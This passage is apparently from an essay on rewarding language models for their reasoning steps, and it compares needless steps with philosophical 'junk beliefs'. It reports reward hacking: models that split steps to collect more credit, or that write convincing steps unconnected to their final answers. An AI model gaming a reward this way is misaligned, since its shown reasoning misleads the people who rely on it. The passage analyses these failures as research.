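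The problem appears to persist in newer methods. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) presents a method that gives credit for the part of a solution before its first error. The paper acknowledges that a model can earn more by splitting a large step into many small ones, and reduces the problem by shortening the part that gets credit. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that models trained with step scores can also write convincing steps unconnected to their final answers.

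Rewarding a model for reasoning steps doesn't always lead to obvious padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a model that earned a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, it averaged 6.1 lines. Correct solutions averaged 6.5 lines, compared with 5.5 for incorrect ones, and a larger share of the lines in correct solutions contained arithmetic, which is some evidence against simple padding. But the bonus didn't increase after the third line, so it gave the model no incentive to write more than three.

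### Idle steps and junk beliefs

A needless step, like a junk belief, can be true, well supported and pointless. A model can always add more such steps by writing another "or" statement, and if the reward is the sum of the step scores, the model gets credit for each one.

But the steps are all meant to lead to the final answer. If we delete a step and the rest of the solution still supports that answer, the step was unnecessary. There is no similar test for the belief that Great Bear Lake is the largest lake entirely in Canada, because a person's beliefs as a whole aren't meant to lead to one answer. The developer, unlike a veritist, also wants correct steps only for what they lead to, so she can call the sum of step scores a bad reward without changing her view of the value of truth.

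The goal also makes it possible to reward progress directly. Liu and colleagues describe a method that scores the solution so far by whether it has increased the chance of solving the problem. If a step raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.6, it could earn 0.2, while a restatement that leaves the chance at 0.6 would earn nothing. But this reward doesn't measure whether the argument needs the step. On an easy problem, the chance may be 0.99 from the start, so even an essential calculation would earn almost nothing.

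Conversely, a step can be useful even if the finished argument doesn't need it. Checking a calculation adds nothing to a proof if the calculation was right, but that isn't known until the check is done. Cheng and colleagues note that habits such as checking and backtracking improve reasoning. Extra explanation can also be useful, for example to a pupil who has never learned about number bases.
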